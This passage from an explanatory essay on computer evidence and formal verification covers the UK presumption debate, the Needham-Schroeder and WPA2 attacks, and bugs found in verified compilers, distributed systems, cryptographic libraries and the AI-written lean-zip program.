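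But the old section 69 was not a strong safeguard. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working. She was not a computer expert, but the court held that someone familiar with a computer's operation could give the evidence the section required.

The Post Office's earlier accounting software, Capture, is another reason for caution. In 1998, while section 69 was still in force, a court convicted the subpostmaster Patricia Owen of stealing £6,000. Forensic investigators later found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent her case to the Court of Appeal. Flinders reports in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* that the Post Office opposes the Capture appeals it has reviewed,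 arguing that other evidence may support those convictions.

Section 69 and the presumption both treat a computer as either working or not working, but a large program can process millions of entries correctly and still get one wrong. To avoid this problem, the proposal in Bentham's Gaze would require disclosure when a party challenges important computer evidence on reasonable grounds. The other side would have to search for and hand over records of known errors, audit reports and evidence of how staff handled faults and software changes. The court would order a closer examination only if those documents revealed a problem or were missing.

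This proposal seems a better compromise than restoring section 69. A competent operator should already have the documents, and undisputed text messages would need no extra work. The proposal still depends on honest disclosure, but missing records would count against the party relying on the computer. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby would go further and require signed certificates that the relevant systems are fit for purpose. A certificate is easier for a court to use, but it could bring back the same yes-or-no answer unless the defendant could see the evidence behind it.

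### The review and the Lords debates

When the Ministry of Justice opened its review in January 2025, it suggested that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as photographs, messages and breathalyser readings. This distinction is hard to defend, because a breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor signal. Sam De Silva, a technology lawyer, told the *Law Gazette* that even apparently simple devices may contain a layer of software.

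The review closed to submissions in April 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti tried to restore section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. She argued that a lone defendant could not look inside the "black box" of a corporation's system. She withdrew the amendment, then on 10 March proposed a narrower one. It would have abolished the presumption but still admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Court rules would have had to give the other side a fair chance to contest the evidence.

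This second version dealt with much of the concern about cost. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, also told the House about a letter on other countries' laws from the minister, Baroness Levitt. According to his account in Parallel Parliament, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that the criminal courts in those countries were still functioning.

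After meeting Levitt, Arbuthnot believed that Levitt would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, instead of changing the statute. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge an error without proper access to the system that produced it. In her speech, recorded in Parallel Parliament, she called the plan a "quick fix" and wanted the presumption itself reconsidered later.

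Chakrabarti withdrew the second amendment too, and the bill became the Victims and Courts Act 2026 on 8 May, according to UK Parliament (2026). Using court rules instead would leave the presumption in place but change how parties can test the evidence. Arbuthnot also asked Levitt to pursue the matter through the Civil Procedure Rules, which would apply when a customer sues a bank over a payment marked "PIN verified".

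## Security protocols that were proved correct and then broken

A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages. Payment cards had been in use for years before Basin and colleagues built a formal model of the protocol that connects card, terminal and bank. For two other well-known protocols, researchers published proofs of security first, but attacks still followed. One is a 1978 method for two computers to confirm each other's identity, and the other is WPA2, which encrypts Wi-Fi traffic. Both proofs covered a narrower situation than the one the attacker created.

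### Three messages and two nonces

In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) designed several protocols for machines that have no other way to verify who they are communicating with. They assumed that an intruder could copy, alter, replay or forge messages on every connection. They wrote that this assumption was the only safe one, though it might seem extreme.

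One of their protocols uses public-key encryption. Each user has a public key, which anyone can look up, and a matching secret key. Anyone can encrypt a message with Alice's public key, but only Alice can decrypt it. The full protocol has seven messages, of which four only fetch public keys from a server. If Alice and Bob already have each other's keys, three remain:

| Message | From and to | Contents | Encrypted with |
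|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Bob | Na, "Alice" | Bob's public key |
| 2 | Bob to Alice | Na, Nb | Alice's public key |
| 3 | Alice to Bob | Nb | Bob's public key |

Alice makes up a random number, Na, for this conversation, and Bob makes up another, Nb. Cryptographers call such a number a nonce, meaning that it is used only once. Only Bob can read Na in message 1, so when it comes back in message 2, Alice concludes that Bob is there. She also knows that he is answering now, because a recording of an old conversation would contain a different number. Bob tests Alice in the same way with Nb.

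The nonces are still useful afterwards, because only Alice and Bob are supposed to know them. *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (Paulson, 2022) explains that public-key encryption takes too much computation for long messages, so the two could calculate a shared session key from the nonces, Na and Nb.

Needham and Schroeder ended their paper by warning that protocols like theirs were prone to "extremely subtle errors" that were unlikely to show up in normal operation. They encouraged others to develop ways of verifying such protocols.

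### What the logic of authentication established

Needham later worked on such a method himself. *A Logic of Authentication* (Burrows, Abadi and Needham, 1989) gives rules for deriving what each participant is entitled to believe after each message. Roughly, one rule is that if you believe only you and Joe know a secret, you should believe that any encrypted message containing it came from Joe.

To use the logic, an analyst lists what the participants believe at the start, rewrites each message as a logical statement and applies the rules. The starting list for the public-key protocol included that Alice believed Na was a secret between her and Bob, and that Bob believed the same of Nb. The derivation concluded that each knew the other's public key and believed that the other accepted a nonce as their shared secret. On this basis, they could exchange data securely.

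The analysis did expose one weakness. Each participant had to assume that the message delivering the other's public key was recent, although nothing in it showed when it was sent. An intruder could therefore replay an old message containing a public key whose matching private key had leaked. Timestamps would fix this. Burrows and colleagues also applied the logic to a draft of the X.509 standard and found two weaknesses an intruder could exploit.

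They acknowledged that they had allowed for hostile intruders but had not tried to deal with an untrustworthy participant or the unauthorised release of secrets.

### Lowe's attack

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how to impersonate a user, Alice, without breaking any encryption. The attacker, here called Ivan, is an ordinary user of the network with his own public key. The attack begins when Alice starts a normal conversation with him.

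| Step | From and to | Contents | Encrypted with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice to Ivan | Na, "Alice" | Ivan's public key |
| 2 | Ivan, posing as Alice, to Bob | Na, "Alice" | Bob's public key |
| 3 | Bob to Alice, but Ivan intercepts it | Na, Nb | Alice's public key |
| 4 | Ivan to Alice | Na, Nb | Alice's public key |
| 5 | Alice to Ivan | Nb | Ivan's public key |
| 6 | Ivan, posing as Alice, to Bob | Nb | Bob's public key |

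Ivan cannot read the message he intercepts in step 3, so he forwards it to Alice unchanged. It looks exactly like the reply she expects from Ivan, with her own nonce and a new one, Nb. She decrypts it and sends Nb back to Ivan, encrypted with his key. Ivan now knows Nb and can pass Bob's test.

Bob believes he is talking to Alice, who has never contacted him. Lowe pointed out that if Bob is a bank, Ivan can include both nonces in a message asking it to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to his own.

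Alice and Bob both followed the protocol. Even an outsider who controlled the whole network could not have carried out this attack, because it requires Alice to encrypt messages with the attacker's own key. The assumption that every participant is honest had excluded it. In the 1989 analysis, Bob initially believes that only he and Alice will know Nb. His conclusions about Alice depend on this belief, which becomes false when she sends Nb to Ivan.

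Lowe later called the 1989 proof "incorrect". His criticism is fair if people read the proof as showing that the protocol was safe on an open network, where users often have to deal with strangers. But Lowe did not point to a faulty step in the derivation, and Burrows and colleagues had explicitly excluded untrustworthy participants in their introduction.

### Adding a name to the second message

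Lowe repaired the protocol by putting Bob's name in message 2, next to the two nonces. If Ivan forwards this message, Alice finds Bob's name where she expects Ivan's and stops. Lowe noted that the repair followed a design principle published in 1994 by Abadi and Needham, the latter of whom had co-designed the original protocol. The principle advises designers to name a participant in a message whenever the message's meaning depends on who that participant is.

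In 1995 Lowe only conjectured that the repaired protocol was safe. *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, published the following year, describes how he checked the original and repaired protocols with a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a model allows and looks for one that violates the specification. His model contained one Alice and one Bob, each able to take part in one run of the protocol, and an intruder who could intercept messages, replay them and build new ones from whatever he had learned. Unlike the intruder in the logic, this one was also a legitimate user.

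The specification required that Bob accept a session with Alice only if Alice had started one with Bob. FDR found the attack above as a sequence of eight events that violated this requirement. It found no violation in the other direction, so the original protocol did protect Alice from someone pretending to be Bob. After Lowe added the name, FDR found no attack. Such checks typically took less than two minutes, but the flaw had gone unnoticed for 17 years.

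A real network has more than two honest users, and each may run the protocol many times. Lowe therefore proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on the small one. He listed the proof's assumptions, including that the intruder could not guess keys or alter an encrypted message without its key. Lowe warned that the second assumption could fail with cipher block chaining, a method of encrypting long messages that may let an attacker cut one into separate encrypted pieces. Other proofs similarly idealise a hash function.

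Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved that the repaired protocol resists arbitrary active attacks when it uses standard encryption methods that have themselves been proved secure. The repair has therefore held under more realistic conditions than those Lowe first checked.

### The Wi-Fi handshake

The designers of WPA2 had to deal with many more details. The Wi-Fi standard that contains it is more than 3,000 pages long. When a phone joins a protected network, the phone and the router carry out a four-way handshake to show that they both know the network's secret, usually a password, and to agree on a fresh session key:

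1. The router sends a nonce.
2. The phone makes its own nonce and combines both with the secret to derive the session key. It sends its nonce to the router, along with a code that only someone with the key could compute.
3. The router derives the same key, checks the code and sends a reply with a similar code. The reply also contains a group key for messages that the router broadcasts to every device.
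4. The phone checks the reply, installs both keys and sends a confirmation. When the confirmation arrives, the router installs the session key too.

After deriving a key, a device must install it in a separate step before using the key to encrypt.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) covers this handshake, the separate handshake that distributes new group keys, and a login method that some networks run beforehand. It proves each part separately and then shows that the results still hold when the parts run together. The paper proves, among other things, that the phone and the router authenticate each other and that their session key stays secret. According to He and colleagues, the proof also holds for various ways of recovering from failures.

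### How a repeated message resets a counter

Twelve years later, Vanhoef and Piessens's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* showed that an attacker within range could read WPA2 traffic without knowing the password or the session key.

WPA2 encrypts each packet with a keystream, a string of bits that the device computes from the session key and a counter. The counter starts at 0 when the device installs the key and goes up by one for each packet. Every packet gets a different keystream as long as no counter value repeats under the same key.

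Radio messages sometimes get lost, so a router sends the third message again if it receives no confirmation. The standard allowed the phone to accept this repeat and reinstall the same session key, which reset the counter to 0.

The attacker relays messages between the phone and the router but holds back the phone's confirmation. The phone has already installed the key and starts sending data. Because the router receives no confirmation, it resends the third message, and the attacker delivers it. The phone reinstalls the key, resets its counter and encrypts its next packets with keystreams it has already used. Some phones rejected an unencrypted third message after installing a key, but Vanhoef and Piessens later found a way around this using a flag from Wi-Fi's power-saving mode.

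A short example shows why reusing a keystream is dangerous. The operation XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. To encrypt a packet P, the device computes C = P XOR K, where K is the keystream. Suppose the phone sends the letter Y, reinstalls the key and then sends the letter N with the same eight bits of keystream:

| | First packet | Second packet |
|---|---|---|
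| Plaintext P | 01011001 (Y) | 01001110 (N) |
| Keystream K | 10110100 | 10110100 |
| Ciphertext C | 11101101 | 11111010 |

The attacker sees only the two ciphertexts. Combining them gives

C1 XOR C2 = (P1 XOR K) XOR (P2 XOR K) = P1 XOR P2 = 00010111,

because K XOR K is all zeros. The keystream has dropped out. If the attacker knows or guesses that the first letter was Y, she computes 00010111 XOR 01011001 = 01001110, which is N. Real packets contain a lot of predictable material, such as standard headers, so an attacker often knows part of one packet and can read the same part of the other.

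The damage depended on which of WPA2's three encryption methods the network used. A white paper also titled *Key Reinstallation Attacks* explains that with CCMP the attacker could decrypt packets, then take over a connection to insert malicious content into an unencrypted web page. With TKIP or GCMP the attacker could also forge packets. Websites that use HTTPS add their own encryption, but the vulnerability's website, KRACK Attacks, warned that there were known ways to bypass it in a worrying number of apps and other programs.

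### What the 2005 proof had left out

The main results of the 2005 proof still held, because the attack did not need to reveal the session key and the phone and the router still agreed on it. Vanhoef noted in conference slides on the attack that other researchers had also proved the encryption method secure. That kind of proof requires a fresh counter value for every packet, but nobody had proved that the handshake would always provide one.

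Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, identified three simplifications in the 2005 proof, any one of which was enough to hide the attack:

- The model did not include the properties of the encryption that protects the data.
- The model left out every counter except the one for the group key.
- The model treated each handshake as a straight line of messages, so a phone could never go back and install a key again.

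Leaving out the encryption only limited the scope of the proof. The treatment of the group-key counter was a more serious problem. He and colleagues had stated that this counter always goes up, but on a device that follows the standard it can go back down. To that extent, their proof was about a slightly different protocol from the one in people's phones.

### A proof that covers the repaired protocol

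Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures in 2017, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. Both rested on informal arguments. In 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens published adaptive attacks that got around both, and suggested further repairs.

Cremers and colleagues modelled WPA2 in Tamarin, the program that Basin's team had used on payment cards, because they wanted better evidence of security than another period without a known attack. Their model includes key installation, repeated messages, the group-key handshake, the power-saving mode and the queue that holds messages before a device sends them. It allows any number of phones and routers, and an attacker who has learned the secrets of some other users. It also deliberately assumes that if a device ever encrypts two different messages with the same key and counter value, the attacker learns the whole key, which is worse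 than what usually happens in practice.

With only two of the repairs in place, Cremers and colleagues proved that the session key and the group keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. One repair stops a device from resetting the counter of a key that is currently installed, and the other makes a phone delete its group key before going to sleep. The proof consists of about 70 smaller results and took Tamarin around two hours. Nearly all of that time went on two results showing that devices do not reuse counter values, which earlier proofs had left out.

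The proof has limits. Cremers and colleagues assumed that a phone and a router never run the four-way and group-key handshakes at the same time on one connection, which they believed the standard implied. They did not settle whether an attacker could still make a phone reinstall a group key, which might let the attacker replay broadcast messages. WPA2's design also still lets an attacker record a handshake and test guesses at a weak password offline.

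### Whether such proofs mislead

A proof can make people too confident. In slides for the talk *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, Vanhoef (2017) recalled a question from a July 2016 PhD defence about whether WPA2 with AES, a standard cipher, was really secure. The answer was that it seemed so, because there had been no attacks in 14 years and there was a proof. But the proof did not cover the part that failed, and nobody had published this kind of attack during those 14 years.

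After the attack became public, Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) and Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* discussed how a protocol with formally verified parts could still fail. Vanhoef and Piessens wrote, after finding ways around the first repairs, that formal modelling would help to secure both the standard and the products that use it. They did not conclude, as one might, that such proofs do more harm than good because they discourage people from looking for flaws.

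They were probably right, because in both cases the attack came from outside what the proof covered. Lowe's attack needed a dishonest participant, and Vanhoef and Piessens's needed a phone that would install the same key twice. A proof that rules out all other attacks saves a great deal of searching, provided that people know which attacks it rules out. Burrows and colleagues had stated their exclusion plainly on the second page. The limits of the Wi-Fi proof were much harder to see, because a reader would have had to compare the model with thousands of pages of the standard. A network engineer who read that the proof covered various ways of recovering from failures might reasonably have thought that these included repeated messages.

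Cremers and colleagues reduced this problem by taking the repairs out of their model and confirming that the key reinstallation attacks reappeared. If the attacks had not reappeared, the model would have been too simple, and a proof based on it would have meant little. Researchers could run the same check for any protocol with known attacks, although it cannot show that a model is detailed enough to reveal new kinds of attack.

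The proof also helps to determine whether a newly reported flaw is in the protocol or in an implementation of it. In the Kr00k vulnerability, some Wi-Fi chips continued to encrypt and send data after a device had disconnected from the network. The standard does not call for this, so Cremers and colleagues could conclude that the fault was in the chips and that their result for the protocol still stood.

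## Formally verified programs and the bugs found in them

The proofs about the Needham-Schroeder protocol and WPA2 were about models of messages. Other researchers prove theorems about program code itself, which involves compilers, memory and files. Some of the best evidence that this works comes from a team that tested a verified compiler and ten ordinary ones with the same tool.

### Testing compilers with random programs

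In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe three years of work with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. Every compiled program printed a checksum of its variables, so if two checksums differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. A majority vote usually showed which one, and nobody had to work out the right answer in advance.

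The hard part for Csmith was generating programs with only one possible meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between several options. Two correct compilers can produce different results for a program that relies on any of these behaviours, so Csmith had to generate programs that did not rely on them.

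The team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A version of the widely used compiler GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux, for example, translated a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. But the team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result from a Csmith program, which supports the case for backups that run different software.

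The verified compiler was CompCert. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) states its theorem that if CompCert successfully compiles a C program and that program runs without undefined behaviour, the machine code has the same observable behaviour as the source.

Csmith still found two main kinds of bug in CompCert. Six of the bugs were in the front end, which reads the C source and was unverified at the time. In one, CompCert treated −1 as larger than a value that could only be 0 or 1. After these reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

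The other two bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, which does not fit in the 16 bits available. The model did not include this limit, so the proof could not rule out such an instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it.

Csmith found no wrong translations in CompCert's verified middle section, which improves the code before the compiler produces machine instructions. It found them in the middle section of every other compiler it tested. By early 2011, Yang and colleagues had used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler they tested in which they could no longer find a wrong translation.

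The testing was random, so it doesn't show that an opponent would fail too. Csmith also left out several features of C, including floating-point numbers and recursion. But the comparison is still strong, because the same tool broke every unverified compiler, and broke the commercial ones within a few hours.

### What CompCert's proof takes on trust

Monniaux and Boulmé examined each part of CompCert's trusted computing base. CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler in the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. A tool called an extractor translates this code into OCaml, and the developers link the result with OCaml code they wrote by hand. CompCert's guarantee therefore depends on the extractor, the OCaml compiler, the models of C and of the processor, and the proof checker itself, which has had about one critical bug a year.

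Monniaux and Boulmé thought it very unlikely that CompCert's developers had accidentally exploited a checker bug, and they knew of no extractor bug that had made CompCert mistranslate a program. They said that machine instructions are typically hard to model correctly, which is consistent with the PowerPC bugs.

Programmers need to take particular care where proved code meets handwritten code. Suppose a programmer declares in Coq that OCaml will supply a number called "size" that is below 10. Coq accepts every theorem that follows from this assumption. If the programmer then sets "size" to 11 in OCaml, no error appears, because the extractor keeps the number and discards the condition. The finished program can then reach cases that the proofs ruled out.

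CompCert's developers avoided this problem by assuming almost nothing about what the handwritten code returns. For example, handwritten code decides which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage. Proved code then checks those decisions, so the large and complicated code that makes them doesn't have to be trusted.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so the service survives if one crashes. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

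"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reported 16 bugs across three such systems. Eleven involved the shim layer, which connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in specifications. Despite more than eight months of searching, the study found none in the notoriously difficult protocols that keep copies of the data consistent across servers. The parts with the bugs were usually only a few hundred lines long.

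One Verdi bug allowed an attacker to hide a second command inside the first. Clients could ask the server for the value stored under a name, such as "key1". The software used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, but it did not check whether a name contained them. The team sent a request whose name included a line break followed by "GET key2" in the right format. The server took it for two requests and sent two replies, while the client expected one. The extra reply was still waiting when the client asked its next question, so every later answer arrived one place late:

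| Client asks for | Correct answer | Answer received |
|---|---|---|
| key1 | value1 | value2, left over from the hidden request |
| key2 | value2 | value1, the answer to the previous question |
| key3 | value3 | value2, the answer to the previous question |

Proving more about how the servers agree would not have helped, because they correctly agreed on a command the client had never meant to send.

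Another bug crashed a Verdi server through a function that came directly from verified code. When one server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a second server called this function to list everything the first had missed. The function ran out of memory, and the proof did not limit how much memory it could use.

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, which is serious in systems meant to survive crashes. The three systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs is weak evidence about commercial software. The bugs' location is more informative. Fonseca and colleagues used it to build tests aimed at the boundary, and those tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

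### When the specification is wrong

IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server had code to ignore repeated requests, but when researchers disabled it by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and did not consider exactly-once execution part of the property they had promised. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. An application that relied on the property's usual meaning could carry out a payment twice.

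*Verifying Verified Code* (Priya, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) looked for such mistakes in a library of basic functions from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS engineers had written 169 small proofs covering more than 20,000 lines of code. For each function, they stated in C what should be true before and after it ran, and a program called CBMC searched for a counterexample. Priya and colleagues moved all 169 proofs to a second tool. They reported no new bugs in the library, but several in the specifications.

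One specification contained a check that could never run. In simplified form, it applied only when a number a was both less than b − 5 and at least b + 5. No number satisfies both conditions, so the check was vacuous, meaning it passed whatever the function did. The programmer had written "and" instead of "or", and the mistake remained for at least two years. CBMC's coverage report showed that the check had not run, but apparently nobody acted on it.

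The proof about multiplication had several problems. The function multiplies two 64-bit numbers, a and b, and must report an error if the product doesn't fit in 64 bits. The specification tested whether their sum fit. If a and b are both 2^33, the product is 2^66, which doesn't fit, but the sum is 2^34, which does. A search over all possible inputs would have exposed the mismatch immediately. But the engineers had restricted a to 0 or the largest 64-bit number to save time, and the wrong test happens to give the right result for those two values.

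AWS corrected the test, but Priya and colleagues also noticed that when engineers prepared the library for CBMC, CBMC's own multiplication function replaced the real one. The proof therefore checked none of the multiplication code that customers run.

After another of the reports, AWS reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed numerous problems. Priya and colleagues had found the vacuous check with a tool that tests whether each check can be reached. Fonseca and colleagues proposed a similar precaution, deliberately breaking the program to see whether the proof fails. Cremers and colleagues did much the same with WPA2 when they removed the repairs from their model.

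### The lean-zip theorem and a hostile file

In 2026, ten AI agents wrote a program called lean-zip and proved theorems about it in Lean. It compresses and unpacks files in common formats such as ZIP. One of its main theorems covers every piece of data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, or about a gigabyte, at every compression level. If lean-zip compresses the data and then decompresses the result, it gets the original back. With C for compression and D for decompression,

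D(C(x)) = x for every x smaller than 1,024³ bytes.

The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification would not lead the AI agent testing the code to give up. Over about 19 hours, the agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of altered inputs and check for crashes. In 105,823,818 runs, the fuzzers found no memory faults in the verified code, but they found one way to crash lean-zip's archive parser and one serious fault in the Lean runtime.

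Nobody had proved anything about the parser, which starts processing a ZIP file by reading its list of contents, including the size of each compressed item. A 156-byte file could list an item as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) in size. The parser requested that much memory without checking the listed size, and crashed. An ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the size of the file.

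The fault in the runtime involved an even larger claim. To store n bytes of data, Lean's runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, because it needs 24 for its own records. A 64-bit computer can count up to 2^64 − 1, after which it starts again at 0, like a four-digit mileage counter that goes from 9999 to 0000. If the file claims the largest possible size, the sum is

24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which wraps around to 23.

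The runtime reserves about 23 bytes but then reads in data as if it had room for 2^64 − 1 bytes, so the data can overwrite whatever lies next to the reserved space. Attackers often use this kind of fault, called a buffer overflow, to take control of a program.

The runtime is part of the trusted computing base of every Lean program, and the fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to the time of the blogger's tests. A fix was pending when the post appeared. If the parser had checked the claimed size against the file's actual size, this particular file would not have triggered the fault.

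The theorem is still true, but it only describes what D does with the output of C, and an attacker can write a file that C would never produce. Suppose a simpler C replaces a run of letters with its length, so that AAAA becomes 4A, and D reverses this. It is easy to prove that D recovers whatever C compressed. But an attacker can send D the file 9000000000000A, which D would expand to nine trillion letters. No input under a gigabyte compresses to that file, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

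A theorem about hostile files would have to start from an arbitrary file y instead. For example, it might state that D(y) always returns either data or an error message and never uses more than a fixed amount of memory. The round-trip theorem would still be useful, because a decompressor that rejected every file would satisfy the new one.

The blogger considered the clean result for the verified code more remarkable than the two bugs. This seems right, given how often memory faults appear in compression software written in C. But the round-trip theorem can't fully explain the result, because it didn't cover most of the damaged files. Lean's own rules, which stop a program from reading past the end of an array, probably explain much of it.

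### The libcrux dispute

Cryptographic software is well suited to formal verification because a rare arithmetic error can expose a secret key. Cryspen maintains libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library written in Rust, and a related library called hpke-rs. In February 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi published a critical study of both. He later replaced the company's name with "CE Labs" in the paper and his posts.

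The revised version of *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Another of the nine was a message counter in hpke-rs that could wrap around to zero and make the software reuse nonces. The attack on WPA2 also caused nonce reuse, by reinstalling a key. The other four vulnerabilities were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi sorts the failures into five types according to how they arose at the verification boundary. He found the same types in Amazon's verified cryptographic code, but he also found that the two projects differed considerably in how well they documented their limits and ran their proofs.

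Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first version a week after it appeared, in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He acknowledged two bugs, one of them his own, and wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far. He said that the project documented which modules were verified, and that users also had to trust the compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools.

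He compared libcrux with HACL*, an older library he had worked on, which has about 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of unverified support code. In nine years, users had mostly found bugs in the unverified code, but the developers had twice found mistakes in the specifications.

Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, answered with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, which describes three of the four errors in specifications and proofs. It is one party's account, but it gives enough detail to check some of the claims.

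The clearest error concerns ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys that should resist quantum computers. At one point, ML-KEM has to multiply a small number y by 3,329, divide by 2^d and round to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing and dropping the fraction. The specification always added 1,664 instead, which is the right number for a neighbouring function that divides by 3,329. With d = 4, the divisor is 16 and the correct number to add is 8:

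| y | Specification | Official standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,664 / 16 = 104 | 8 / 16, which gives 0 |
| 1 | 4,993 / 16, which gives 312 | 3,337 / 16, which gives 208 |

Symbolic Software goes too far in claiming that the two disagree on every input for each value of d that ML-KEM uses. With d = 11 and y = 0, the specification gives 1,664 / 2,048, which rounds down to 0, the correct answer. But the specification is plainly wrong for most of these values.

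The Rust code added the right number, so users got correct results, but it didn't match the specification, and a proof that it did should have been impossible to complete. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed because the build settings made the verifier accept that proof without checking it. The verifier also accepted, without checking, a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit in a single bit. Cryspen's status page listed the module containing that lemma as fully verified.

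One point still in dispute is whether these errors contradict Bhargavan's statement. In the two cases where the specification was wrong and the Rust code was right, he could fairly say that the code had no bug. But this is a weak defence if the verifier never checked the proof, because then the code was not verified against anything. In his own account of HACL*, he also counts specification mistakes as bugs in the project.

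The two sides also disagree about how changes to the code were checked. Bhargavan wrote that every change had to pass verification again before Cryspen accepted it. Symbolic Software said it had searched the whole repository and found no place where the automatic checks turned on verification for the slower modules, which contained the false lemma. If that is accurate, a change could pass the automatic checks while some proofs went unchecked.

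Symbolic Software also objected to how Cryspen handled the reports. It said that Bhargavan's reply left out four of six vulnerabilities, including the repeated nonces, and that Cryspen had blocked its account and closed its proposed fixes. The reply did leave out those four, but Cryspen's advisory of the same day, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-21481* (2026), lists a fix for one of them, a crash caused by a malformed message, and credits Kobeissi with reporting it first. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which strongly favors Kobeissi, reports that Cryspen filed further advisories in March with the severity ratings he had proposed. It also quotes Bhargavan telling The Register, "we did not do great with these advisories."

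In April, Kobeissi turned to deliberate attacks on the verification process. Cryspen uses hax to translate Rust code into a model that a verifier can check. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) and an accompanying post (Symbolic Software, 2026) describe Rust programs written so that the model differs from the code that runs. Each program had to compile, pass through hax without a warning, pass ordinary tests, and contain a security flaw missing from the model.

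In these examples, the threat model differs from that of the February bugs. The attacker contributes code to the project, and the adversarial input is the source code itself. A reviewer therefore can't rely on a successful proof when accepting code from a stranger, though the examples don't show that anyone has planted such code in libcrux.

### Errors that Apple's tests would have missed

Apple published a more favourable account in May 2026, *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto*. The corecrypto library runs on more than 2.5 billion devices. Apple verified its versions of ML-KEM and of ML-DSA, a related method for digital signatures.

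Apple's verification work revealed a missing step in an early version of its ML-DSA code. In rare cases, a number could fall outside the range that the next part of the program expected, which would make the result wrong. Apple says its existing tests would not have caught the mistake. It also found an error in someone else's published proof and repaired it for the values its own code uses. Apple made both corrections before the code reached customers.

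The missing step shows why proving each subroutine correct separately is not enough. A subroutine can be correct for every input in its range and still receive a number outside that range from the subroutine before it. Apple therefore proved that the whole sequence matched the official standard, which took more than 50,000 proof steps. It also proved that each part its engineers had rewritten by hand in machine instructions gave the same results as the C version it replaced.

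Apple is describing its own work here, but it released the code, proofs and tools so that others can examine them. The main gaps it reported are that the proof assumes the compiler translates the C code correctly, and that one of the tools could not cover every message length for ML-DSA, so Apple relied on ordinary tests there. Apple's engineers also translated the official standards into formal language by hand, so comparing that translation with the standards would be a good first step for outside reviewers.

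## Proof checkers that accepted false theorems

The guarantees for CompCert, lean-zip and corecrypto depend on the programs that checked their proofs. If such a program is unsound, it can accept a false theorem. In 2026, people working with AI models found several ways to make Lean, Rocq and independent checkers for Lean do this.

### A small kernel and one contradiction

Most of a proof assistant does not have to be trusted. In Lean, a large program, the elaborator, turns what the user writes into an explicit proof in a minimal language. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks this proof step by step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor, who needs to know whether the accounts balance but not how the business works. The kernel should reject any invalid proof that results from an error in the elaborator, but nothing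 else in Lean would catch an error in the kernel itself.

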